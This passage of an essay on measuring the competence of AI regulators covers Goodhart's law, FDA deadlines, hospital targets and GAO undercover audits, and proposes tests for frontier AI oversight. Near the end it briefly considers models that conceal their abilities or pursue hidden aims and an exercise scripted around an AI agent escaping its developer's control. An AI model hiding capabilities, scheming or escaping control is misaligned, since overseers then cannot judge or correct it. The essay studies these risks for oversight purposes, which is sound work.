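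The formula made this problem worse, because questions about aircraft design are a small part of a list that also covers pilots' licences and runways. The design questions don't apply to most countries, which design no aircraft, yet many of these countries relied on the FAA's judgement of the 737 MAX. Frontier AI could be similar if most governments rely on the two or three that can test the most advanced models. The competence of those few would then matter far more than a world average.

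### Japan before Fukushima

In June 2007, less than four years before the meltdowns at Fukushima, ten experts from nine countries and two IAEA staff spent six days reviewing Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). Japan's nuclear regulation was well staffed. NISA had about 350 people working on nuclear safety, a support organisation had about 460 and a supervisory commission had about 110.

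The team praised Japan's legal framework as comprehensive. It also listed NISA's programme for managing relations with the industry and the public as a good practice. The programme included regular meetings between the head of NISA and the presidents of power companies. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, but the team judged it "effectively independent" of the promoting agency and suggested only that the law could reflect this more clearly.

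The Japanese commission that investigated the accident, however, held 900 hours of hearings and found that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The IAEA's reviewers had less than a week, and they spoke mostly to officials and companies with no reason to describe their relationship as too close. Visitors also have little chance of telling whether a programme of friendly meetings is a sign of good communication or of capture.

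The reviewers did notice serious weaknesses, and a harsher team could have written a damning report from the same evidence. Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand, because officials considered the preventive measures sufficient. They left precautions against such accidents to the companies. The lack of rules was arguably the most important fact in the report, but the team only suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach. The team also reported that problems at foreign plants had usually not led to changes in Japan, and that some companies had concealed problems at their own plants. It noted that generalist officials changed jobs every two to three years, and suggested that NISA consider other patterns of rotation.

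The review couldn't have caught everything, because a regulator can have a sound procedure when reviewers visit and fail to use it the following year. According to a news report carried by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities, the IAEA found after the accident that calculations made between 2007 and 2009 had shown a tsunami of about 15 metres could hit the plant, and that NISA did not require TEPCO to act promptly on them. Most of that failure must have come after the visit.

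Nobody made sure that Japan acted on the findings, either. Associated Press (2016) quoted a Japanese regulator as saying that the 2007 team had already raised problems with inspections and that Japan had done nothing about them. The IAEA did not return for a follow-up review before the accident. Its next full review, in 2016, took a team of 17 people 12 days, according to Claims Journal (2016). That team found that NISA's successor was independent and transparent, but called for more competent inspectors and a change in the law to make inspections more flexible.

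These two cases show that a good rating doesn't guarantee a regulator will prevent disaster. They don't show that ratings are worthless, since we know about both regulators only because disaster followed. Suppose assessors rate 50 regulators highly and 50 poorly, and disasters then happen under two of the first group and eight of the second. Newspapers would write about the two highly rated regulators, even though disasters were four times as common under the poorly rated ones. To find out whether real ratings predict disasters in this way, researchers would need to follow all the regulators, including the poorly rated ones that had no disaster.

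### Tools for AI regulators

No equivalent of the IAEA or ICAO systems exists for AI. Governments instead have tools that regulators can use to assess themselves, and indices that rank whole countries.

In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, published *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a study for the British government based on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes. AI was changing the fields these regulators oversaw, and many had barely begun to prepare. The study found gaps at three levels: individual staff, whole organisations and the regulatory system, where bodies coordinated too little. It proposed a shared hub, based at an independent institution, to supply training and expertise that small regulators could not afford on their own.

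The division into levels is useful for frontier AI because assessing each body separately would miss any problems in how the bodies work together. A country could have excellent testers in one institute and strong legal powers in another office, and still fail because the testers' findings reach the office too late.

*The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* is more practical. It divides regulation into stages and each stage into activities, and regulators can assess themselves at three levels. The summary assessment gives an overview of the whole organisation, the stage assessment covers one stage at a time, and the activity assessment covers individual tasks. The levels suit people with different roles, who can use the more detailed ones to follow up a concern. The report comes with a workbook for recording the answers.

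The imaginary Authority shows why the detail matters, though a busy regulator will be tempted to stop at a summary rating. At that level, the Authority's managers might reasonably rate it as fairly capable, since most of its work is in good order. If they assessed the monitoring stage separately, they would probably notice a weakness. Only an assessment of individual activities would require them to rate something as specific as testing a model for dangerous capabilities, which nobody can do.

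Australia's Regulator Maturity Model is for national regulators of every kind. According to the Department of Finance's *Regulator Maturity Model and Self-Assessment tool*, it is voluntary, and the department recommends using it every two years. Regulators rate themselves at one of four levels on 12 capabilities, two for each of six principles. The department's *About the Regulator Maturity Self-Assessment tool* gives an example in which a regulator gets four ratings of "embedded" and one of "developing" for a capability. The overall rating is "embedded" because most of the answers are at that level. This rating doesn't reflect the one weak answer, which WHO's approach would draw attention to.

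Many of the Australian questions are about whether the regulator has a process, such as one for reviewing its activities or developing its staff. The model deliberately does not assess individual decisions, so a regulator could reach a high level while approving AI models it should have stopped. The department does tell regulators to write down what they do, how and how often, and suggests involving colleagues from outside to counter "positivity bias". It keeps individual regulators' results confidential, which makes honest answers more likely but prevents the public from checking them.

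Indices measure a regulator's work less directly. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, created the Government AI Readiness Index to measure how ready governments were to use AI in public services. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the index covers 195 governments with roughly 40 indicators and measures the prerequisites for governance rather than outcomes. A country with good universities, fast internet and a national AI strategy can score well even if it employs no one who has examined a frontier model. The index can still help a development agency identify where basic skills are lacking.

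None of these tools was made for frontier models. The Turing framework would probably be the easiest to adapt because it already breaks the work down into activities. It would need to include the activities that matter for frontier AI, such as eliciting hidden abilities, judging a safety case and controlling access to dangerous test results, and to define good performance for each. At present, two regulators could give themselves the same rating for "testing models" even if one runs a published set of questions and the other spends weeks trying to break the safeguards.

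### Who should do the assessing?

Self-assessment is the cheapest option and avoids secrecy problems because officials can already see their own files. The Australian tool takes up to six weeks. But a regulator has a reason to report gaps if it wants a bigger budget, or to hide them if its head is up for reappointment. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports a similar concern about AI in British public services, where oversight often relies on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wants more independent scrutiny.

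Peer reviewers know the work and have less at stake, but they usually know the people they are reviewing. The IAEA carried out its first full review of this kind in France in 2006, and the president of the French regulator led the team that went to Japan the next year. This isn't improper, since the best reviewers will often be people who run such agencies, but reviewers who expect their colleagues to review them later have a reason to be polite. The pool of reviewers would be far smaller in frontier AI. If only three or four bodies can test advanced models, they would have to review one another while also depending on one another for information.

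The reviewers would also lack an agreed standard. The IAEA's team could compare NISA with written requirements, such as having enough staff to judge any work by consultants. A team from the UK's AI Security Institute visiting the EU's AI Office would have little to compare it with except the Institute's own practices.

An outside auditor can be more independent because they have no agency of their own to protect, but this depends on who appoints and pays them, as pollution auditing in Gujarat showed. Japan chose the scope of its 2007 review, and an AI regulator with the same freedom could leave out the team it was worried about. It would be better for a parliament or a national audit office to commission the review. ICAO's rule that missing evidence counts against the state would also help, because otherwise a regulator could avoid a bad finding by keeping poor records.

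| | Self-assessment | Peer review | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of bias | Interest in the result, blind spots | Courtesy between colleagues, shared habits | Dependence on whoever appoints and pays |
| Cost | Low, mostly staff time | Moderate, but takes scarce specialists from their work | Highest if the auditor has to hire specialists |
| Access to secret material | Full | Limited, especially for foreigners | Can be full if the law provides for it |
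| Technical knowledge | Whatever the regulator has | Usually good | Often poor without specialist help |

Peer review need not take much staff time. The main visit to Japan took 12 people six days, or 72 person-days, which is about three and a half person-months. In the earlier example of a regulator's workload, one thorough model assessment took 12 person-months. Preparation, travel and the time officials spend answering questions would add to the time a review takes, but even if they tripled the total, the review would take less staff time than assessing one model.

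Secrecy is harder to deal with. To judge whether a regulator reached the right decision, an assessor has to see what it saw, which may include a developer's trade secrets, details of a model's defences and instructions that make the model help with a weapon. The developer won't want foreign officials to read these, and nor may a government. But assessors who see only the manuals and the organisation chart can assess only the regulator's paperwork. The IAEA's reviewers aimed for "sufficient contact with reality", which in frontier AI would mean sitting in on a real test of a model.

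One solution is to divide the work. A national auditor with a legal right to see everything could pick the cases and bring in a few specialists with security clearance to review them. Foreign peers could examine the testing methods on a publicly available model, without seeing the confidential cases. The regulator's self-assessment would give both groups a starting point, and any large difference between its ratings and theirs would be worth knowing about. The auditor could publish the ratings and the deadlines for improvements without revealing anything about a model, and return after a year to check which deadlines the regulator had met.

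## How can a measure of competence miss what matters?

Outside reviewers can misjudge a regulator because they see too little of it, as probably happened in Japan before Fukushima. A measure can also fail because people respond to it. If a regulator's budget or its director's job depends on a number, officials have a reason to raise it, and the easiest way may not be to do the work better.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

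The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed the problem in monetary policy. He wrote in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose able regulators usually test more frontier models than weak regulators do. An outsider can then use the number of tests to help judge a regulator's competence. But if ministers start to reward regulators for reaching 45 tests a year, the weak ones will find a way to reach 45 too, and the number will no longer distinguish them from the able ones.

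Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, made a similar observation in the 1970s and added that the work being measured also suffers. School tests, one of his examples, are a reasonable guide to what pupils know as long as teachers teach the whole subject. Once teachers teach to the test, the scores become less informative and the pupils' education gets worse. Similarly, a badly chosen target could make a regulator worse at its job as well as harder to judge.

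### Four ways for a measure to fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), of which only the adversarial one requires anyone to cheat.

Regressional failure happens because every measure contains some error, so whoever picks the highest score tends to pick a lucky one. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. For regulators, imagine an index in which both competence and the errors follow a bell curve. Then:

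expected lead in competence = lead in score × share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences

If that share is half, a regulator that scores 20 points above the average is probably only about 10 points better than average. An assessor who knows the share can correct for this, so regressional failure is the easiest of the four to deal with.

Errors in a measure do more damage when a few of them are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that is the sum of the true goal and an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the damage is slight. But if very large errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a worse result. Suppose most regulators report between 10 and 60 model tests a year, but a few count every automated run and report thousands. Ranking regulators by the number of tests they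 report would then put those that count most loosely at the top.

In extremal failure, a relationship that holds within the usual range does not hold outside it. Among regulators that take between six and twelve weeks to answer a developer, the faster ones may well be better organised. But a regulator that answers a 500-page safety case in a day has probably not read it. Data from ordinary regulators would not reveal this, because none of them has tried to answer so fast.

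Causal failure happens when something else produces both the measure and the good result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained to score well on an imperfect measure, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. Likewise, regulators that investigate thoroughly may publish long reports because they have more to report. If a minister orders every regulator to publish 100 pages, they will write more without investigating more thoroughly.

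Adversarial failure is deliberate manipulation of a measure, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes as gaming. The pollution auditors in Gujarat did this when they reported readings just under the legal limit. In frontier AI, officials may want their regulator to look better than it is, and a developer that prefers a weak regulator may be willing to help them.

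### When measured work crowds out other work

A target can do harm even when the officials are honest and the count is accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explained why with a model of an employer and a worker who divides effort between several tasks. The employer can measure the results of some tasks but not of others. In its simplest form:

pay = fixed sum + bonus rate × measured output

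An extra hour earns the worker a bonus only if it is spent on the measured task, so the worker moves hours there from the unmeasured task. A higher bonus rate moves more of them. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer does better with a low bonus or none, provided that people will do a reasonable amount of work without one. Holmstrom and Milgrom can therefore account for fixed wages even in jobs where good measures of output exist.

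Suppose an AI regulator has 1,000 hours of expert time. A model test takes 20 hours, and an investigation into why something went wrong takes 250.

| Tests | Hours spent on tests | Hours left | Investigations it can complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 240 | 760 | 3 |
| 25 | 500 | 500 | 2 |
| 37 | 740 | 260 | 1 |
| 45 | 900 | 100 | 0 |

If the regulator runs 25 tests, it has time for two investigations. If it has to meet a target of 45, it has 100 hours left, which is too few for even one. It gives up two investigations to run 20 more tests, so the target does harm if an investigation is worth more than ten tests. An investigation could easily be worth more, for example if it reveals why a dangerous model passed its test. But a reader of the annual report would see only that testing had risen by 80%.

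Conscientious officials might try to save the investigations by cutting each test from 20 hours to 11. They could then complete 45 tests in 495 hours and still have time for two investigations. The published figures would look excellent, but each test would be little more than half as thorough, and officials would probably first cut the slow work of drawing out a model's hidden abilities.

The model assumes that the tasks compete for time. If testing AI models taught staff things they needed for investigations, rewarding testing could improve both. That may be true of a new regulator's first few tests, but it seems unlikely to be true of the 45th.

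### Deadlines for drug reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine, has had deadlines for its reviews since 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay fees that would fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. The limit was six months for the most important drugs and twelve months, later cut to ten, for the rest. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

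*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. For an important drug still under review, approval became eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, whereas before the deadlines existed it had been less likely in the sixth. Carpenter and colleagues point out that anyone can see a missed deadline at once, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Speed was therefore a measured task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense, while care was not.

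Whether the rush made drugs less safe is disputed. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a withdrawal or a "black box" warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label) as a severe problem. Critics found errors in the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA had missed many too. The corrected rates were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few mistakes could change them noticeably.

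The 2012 article used 337 drugs and reached a similar result. For a drug approved in the last two months before its deadline, the odds of a later black box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that these data also contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting both, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was among the FDA officials who had disputed the 2008 article, so both sides had a stake in the result. The rush before deadlines is well supported, but its effect on safety is less certain than the large odds suggest.

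Similar surges happen where no formal target can explain them. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also surged before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved during these surges later had more reports of serious side effects, although those approved in December were no more novel than the rest.

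Cohen and colleagues think that officials were trying to finish pending applications, and that they leaned towards approval because people compare drug regulators by how many drugs they approve. They add that the overall effect on the public is unclear, since patients may have benefited from getting a drug sooner. Even so, a public count seems to have influenced regulators who had no quota to meet, and a published count of AI models tested could influence AI regulators in the same way.

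### Targets in English hospitals

From 2001, the British government rated every public health care organisation in England from zero to three stars. The ratings depended on about 50 targets, a few of which counted most, and managers of poorly rated organisations risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

Reported performance improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services managed only 40% before the ratings, but by 2003 even the worst reached nearly 70%.

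Some of this was manipulation. Inspectors found evidence that staff in a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet a target of finding emergency patients a bed within 12 hours.

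The worst example fits the multitask model almost exactly. A large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The star ratings also failed to reflect important parts of medical quality. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

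Nobody systematically audited the figures, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real. Patient surveys give a rough idea. In 2004–05 the official figures showed 96% of emergency patients seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they were. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so waiting times probably did improve, though by much less than the government claimed.

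Bevan and Hood compare the ratings with Soviet production targets, which planners often based on the previous year's output. A sensible factory manager beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%, because a large success would bring a harder target the next year. Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, found the classic Soviet forms of gaming elsewhere in British government. An AI regulator that could do 60 good tests might similarly report 47 against a target of 45, and an outsider would underestimate what it could do.

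### Form without function

Officials sometimes do the measured work properly but fail at the next step. Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank with over $200 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023 at an estimated cost of $16.1 billion to the national deposit insurance fund, according to an official review quoted by beSpacific. A month later the Federal Reserve (2023), the US central bank, published a review of its own supervision. The review mainly blamed the bank's managers and board, but it also found that Fed supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and, when they did identify problems, had not done enough to get the bank to fix them.

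Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed, three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). An assessor who counted the warnings issued might have concluded that these supervisors were unusually active, but nearly the same records would have alarmed an assessor who counted the warnings still open.

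Individual examiners may not deserve all the blame. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review, wrote in the accompanying letter that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on bankregblog, notes that he also concluded that a change in supervisory policy had reduced standards and impeded supervision.

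A warning that nobody follows up looks like supervision but doesn't work as supervision. The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe whole agencies like this, and call the process that produces them "isomorphic mimicry". The idea comes partly from biology, where some harmless snakes have evolved the colours of venomous ones. A government can similarly give a weak agency the laws, organisation chart and job titles of a successful foreign one. Donors who judge by appearances then give money and approval, so the agency has little reason to learn how to do the work.

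A new AI regulator could easily resemble a successful agency without being competent. Within a year, its founders could copy the British institute's name, set up a scientific advisory board, publish a template for safety cases and sign agreements with developers. None of this would require finding a fault in a model or persuading a developer to fix it. An assessor with a checklist would probably still give the regulator a good score, because most checklists describe what successful agencies have.

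Every new agency needs procedures, and borrowing good ones saves time, so copying is a bad sign only if the procedures never come to affect decisions. If a regulator has received 20 safety cases in three years and has never asked a developer to change one, either the developers are remarkably good or its reviews are mostly a formality.

### Five likely measures of an AI regulator

Governments and journalists will probably judge AI regulators by whatever they can count, and each of the obvious counts can rise while competence falls.

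The number of models tested is the most tempting measure of competence, because people expect a regulator to test models. A regulator could go from 20 models a year to 60 by replacing long examinations with a published set of questions that runs overnight. It could also count five sizes of the same model as five models, or test the models that developers are most willing to lend. Its best testers might then leave for more interesting work, and the regulator would be less able to examine a dangerous model even though it had tested a record number that year.

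Requests for information take little effort to send, but the replies can take a long time to read. If 30 companies each reply with 200 pages and an expert can read 20 pages an hour, reading the replies takes 300 hours, nearly a third of the 1,000 expert hours in the earlier example. A regulator that loses its specialists may send more requests, because the remaining officials don't know which documents matter and ask for everything, or because their first letter is vague and they have to send a second. The European Commission showed that it was willing to use its powers when it wrote to more than 30 companies in August 2026, but how well it uses the answers will be better evidence of its competence.

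Fines are hard to interpret even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Proving that a safeguard was inadequate, and defending that finding in court, takes far more expertise than proving that a company filed a document late. A regulator whose engineers have left might therefore drop two difficult cases, take up ten easy ones and impose five times as many fines. A very good regulator might impose hardly any, because developers fix problems when it first raises them. A low count of recorded incidents is just as ambiguous.

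The number of PhDs hired ignores departures. If 12 people with doctorates join in a year and 15 leave, the regulator can announce 12 expert hires despite having three fewer experts. High turnover can even raise the count, since every departure creates a vacancy to fill. The link between doctorates and skill is probably also a case of causal failure. Good testers of AI models may often have a doctorate because the same curiosity led them to both, but a doctorate in another field doesn't teach anyone to test a model. A manager under pressure to hire PhDs might reject a brilliant tester who never finished a degree.

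Developers' satisfaction can be the most misleading of the five measures, because the quickest way to please a developer is to stop asking it difficult questions. An oversight body that depends on developers to lend it their models has the strongest incentive to do this. Low satisfaction doesn't prove competence either, since developers have good reason to resent an official who keeps asking for the same file. A survey could still be useful if it asked for facts, such as whether officials understood the evidence or found a mistake that the company's own staff had missed.

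### Would it be better not to measure?

Agencies without measures fail too, so these problems are not a reason to leave regulators alone. Long waits for hospital treatment had been a chronic problem in Britain for 40 years before England introduced targets. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt England's star ratings, so Bevan and Hood could compare the results. By March 2003 virtually no patient in England had officially been waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Auditors found deliberate misreporting at three of the 41 English hospital organisations they checked in 2002, which seems too little to explain the whole difference.

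The FDA had no time limits on its reviews in the two decades before 1992, and its critics complained that it was too slow. Patients can die waiting for a good drug as well as from taking a bad one, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. If nobody measures an AI regulator, its minister will judge it by its reputation, the confidence of its director or the latest scandal. Officials can manipulate these impressions too, and nobody can audit them.

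The risk depends mainly on how much of the job the measure covers and how much the people being measured stand to gain or lose. A target for answering developers' routine questions within a week is probably harmless, because the task is simple and takes little of the experts' time. But tying half the regulator's budget to the number of models tested would be reckless.

### Making measures harder to game

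Adding more measures, the usual remedy, does not always prevent neglect. English hospitals had about 50 measures and still neglected what was left out. Bevan and Hood conclude from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion. Choosing measures that are hard to improve together by cheating helps more. An assessor could combine the number of tests with the results of independently repeating some of them, since officials who rushed their tests to raise the total would do worse on the repeats. Repeating five 20-hour tests would take 100 hours. But this would not prevent the neglect of investigations, which would need their own measure or a separate team whose hours nobody may transfer to testing.

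Keeping the details of an assessment secret also makes gaming harder. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are working or what speed triggers them. An assessor could publish the skills to be examined in advance and reveal the particular cases only afterwards. The regulator would then have to prepare for the whole range of skills, and the public could still check that the assessment was fair. But cases would become known as they were reused, especially among a handful of AI bodies whose staff know one another, so the assessor would have to keep producing new ones.

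Rotating the indicators works in a similar way. Suppose an assessor publishes a list of ten but scores only three, picked at random at the end of each year. Each indicator then has a 30% chance of counting, so officials who want a reliably good score have to do reasonably well on all ten. The drawback is that nobody can follow a trend from year to year, which matters when the regulator is new and people want to know if it is improving. As a compromise, the assessor could keep two or three indicators permanently and rotate the rest. Officials could still neglect work that isn't on the list.

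The most thorough remedy is to use measures only for learning and attach no reward to them. Bevan and Hood quote a description of most indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that they show where to start asking questions but don't answer them. If the average test falls from 20 hours to 11, managers should ask why, because the testers may have found a better method or may be cutting corners. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if their bonuses don't depend on it. But a measure without consequences is easy to ignore, and it is hard to keep it free of consequences. A minister may promise to use it only for learning and then quote it in a budget dispute. It may therefore be safer for a regulator to keep its detailed figures internal and answer to parliament through outside reviews of actual cases.

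Someone has to check the data, whichever measures a government chooses. The auditors who visited the 41 hospital organisations found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, though most of the errors were not deliberate. Bevan and Hood also recommend unannounced visits, because staff often tell visitors about problems that don't show up in the figures. In the 1990s, far too many children died after heart surgery at a hospital in Bristol. The star ratings introduced later would not have detected this, but some of the staff were distressed by what was happening and might have told a visitor.

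## How could the competence of a frontier AI regulator be tested?

An examiner can test whether a regulator's officials can do the work, which its manuals and annual totals don't show, by giving them a problem whose answer the examiner already knows. American auditors have tested several public bodies this way, often without telling them, and parts of the method would also work for frontier AI regulators.

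### Undercover tests in other fields

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For GAO's report *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators invented four manufacturers and submitted 20 fictitious products to a government scheme that certifies energy-efficient goods. The scheme certified 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. One certified product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator.

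So many products got through because officials required independent verification for only four of the 20 and otherwise relied on the manufacturers' own figures. Verification worked in the two cases where a firm chosen by the scheme had to carry it out. An AI regulator that accepted developers' evaluation results without repeating any would have the same weakness. But a fair test must also include sound cases. Every product in this one was fictitious, so a scheme that rejected all applications would have got a perfect score.

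For *Nuclear Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), investigators set up three fictitious companies, rented an empty building for each and applied for licences to hold dangerous radioactive material. They got one licence. In the other two cases, officials visited the site and asked enough questions to stop the application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then began training officials to inspect more thoroughly on such visits. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the applications arrived in the first half of 2015 and GAO revealed the test that October.

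Stopping two out of three false applications is very weak evidence of competence. Officials with only a 50% chance of stopping each one would still stop at least two of three half the time. Repeating the test gives stronger evidence, and GAO had first tested the licensing programme covertly in 2007. In 2022 GAO used a forged licence to buy radioactive material from two vendors, then refused delivery. That tested how sellers verify licences, so the results of the three tests don't form a trend.

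GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes a test of the committees that approve experiments on people. One committee approved a fictitious medical device and recorded that it was "probably very safe", while two others rejected it on safety grounds. Giving several reviewers the same file helps to distinguish a weak reviewer from a difficult case.

As of October 2026, there was no known comparable test of an AI body. Recent schemes for rating AI oversight rely on documents instead. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top mark for resources and expertise to a policy that guarantees long-term funding, requires high-level expertise and includes plans for recruiting and keeping staff. A government could earn that mark before hiring anyone. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates 24 countries on 22 indicators,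 also using public information.

### Six abilities and how to test them

The scheme below is an illustration based on the tasks of a frontier AI regulator. Some parts resemble published proposals, which are named where they come up, but no source proposes the whole scheme.

| Ability | Indicator | Direct test | Data needed | Main way it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is being built | Share of frontier models on the regulator's list before release | Officials describe a sample of unreleased models | Developers' records, purchases of computing power | The list may use an outdated definition of "frontier" |
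| Testing models independently | Share of known dangerous abilities that testers find | Blind repetition of a developer's evaluation | The same model version, tools and scoring rules | Results may differ because methods differ |
| Finding flaws in a safety case | Share of flawed dossiers flagged, and share of sound ones flagged | Dossiers with planted flaws | Past safety cases, a sealed answer key | Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones |
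| Detecting concealed or unreported incidents | Share of known serious incidents found before the developer disclosed them | Exercise in which a developer leaves out an incident | Logs, reports from staff and victims | Nobody can count incidents that stay hidden |
| Acting in time | Decision time divided by the interval between frontier releases | Timed exercise with a proven fault | Dated case files, release dates | Approving everything is quick |
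| Revising its view | Accuracy of forecasts before and after new evidence | Scored forecasts | Dated forecasts, agreed outcomes | The questions may be too easy |

To test the first ability, an examiner could pick ten unreleased models and ask officials for six facts about each. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes a registry that would supply the answers. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, its training data, the tests they have run and what they know about its abilities and risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, which would give the examiner a second source to compare with the regulator's list. But buyers' checks wouldn't reveal models that a developer uses only internally.

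The list also depends on what officials look for. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most frontier AI rules relied on the idea that models become more capable mainly through larger initial training runs. Models can also improve by reasoning for longer when they answer. A regulator that tracked only the computing power used in training could have a complete list by its own definition and still miss a dangerous model.

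In a blind repetition, the regulator's testers get the model and a description of the developer's evaluation, but not the results. They run the evaluation themselves, and an examiner compares their results with the developer's. Both teams must use the same scoring rules. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it evaluated the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused. If a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25, its score is 65% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 53% if they are left out. Two equally skilled teams could therefore differ by 25 points because they scored refusals differently.

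Open-ended attempts to break a model's safeguards are even harder to repeat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the results can depend heavily on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. So a regulator's disagreement with the developer is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that either is incompetent, and their agreement proves little if both missed the same ability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that compulsory evaluation isn't enough if a model can conceal what it can do. An examiner could therefore include in the test a model trained to hide a known, harmless ability, and see whether the regulator's testers can get it to reveal that ability.

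An incident exercise follows a script, which might involve an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control. On Monday an outside company reports strange traffic from the developer's network. On Wednesday the developer files a routine report that doesn't mention the traffic, and on Thursday an employee sends an anonymous tip. The examiner records when officials connect these facts, request the logs and find the agent. Some scripts should contain no incident, so that officials gain nothing by treating every odd event as an emergency.

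Few governments appear ready for such tests. The World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in only six of the 24 countries it studied. Seven had such arrangements for sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. Some countries may have arrangements that they don't publish, but many would probably have little to test.

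To measure action separately from detection, the examiner can hand officials a proven fault and time how long they take to get it repaired or the release delayed. The result means more when compared with the pace of the industry:

time ratio = days from evidence to effective decision ÷ days between frontier releases

A regulator that needs 60 days to decide on a model has a ratio of 0.67 if a frontier model comes out every 90 days. If the interval falls to 45 days, the ratio rises to 1.33 even though the officials are no slower. If they handle one model at a time, they will decide on about six models a year while developers release eight. With a ratio above 1, officials may still avoid a backlog by working on several cases at once, but a newer model will typically be out before they have decided on the last one.

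### A worked test with 40 dossiers

Suppose a national audit office prepares 40 short dossiers, each containing a safety case and its evidence. It plants one serious flaw in each of 20 and leaves the other 20 sound. The imaginary AI Institute, with its 40 engineers and no legal powers, has to say which dossiers it would send back and why.

Real reviews show what kinds of flaws to plant. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined a safety case Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. The reviewers objected that the company had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether the case covered the model alone or also its tools and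 memory.

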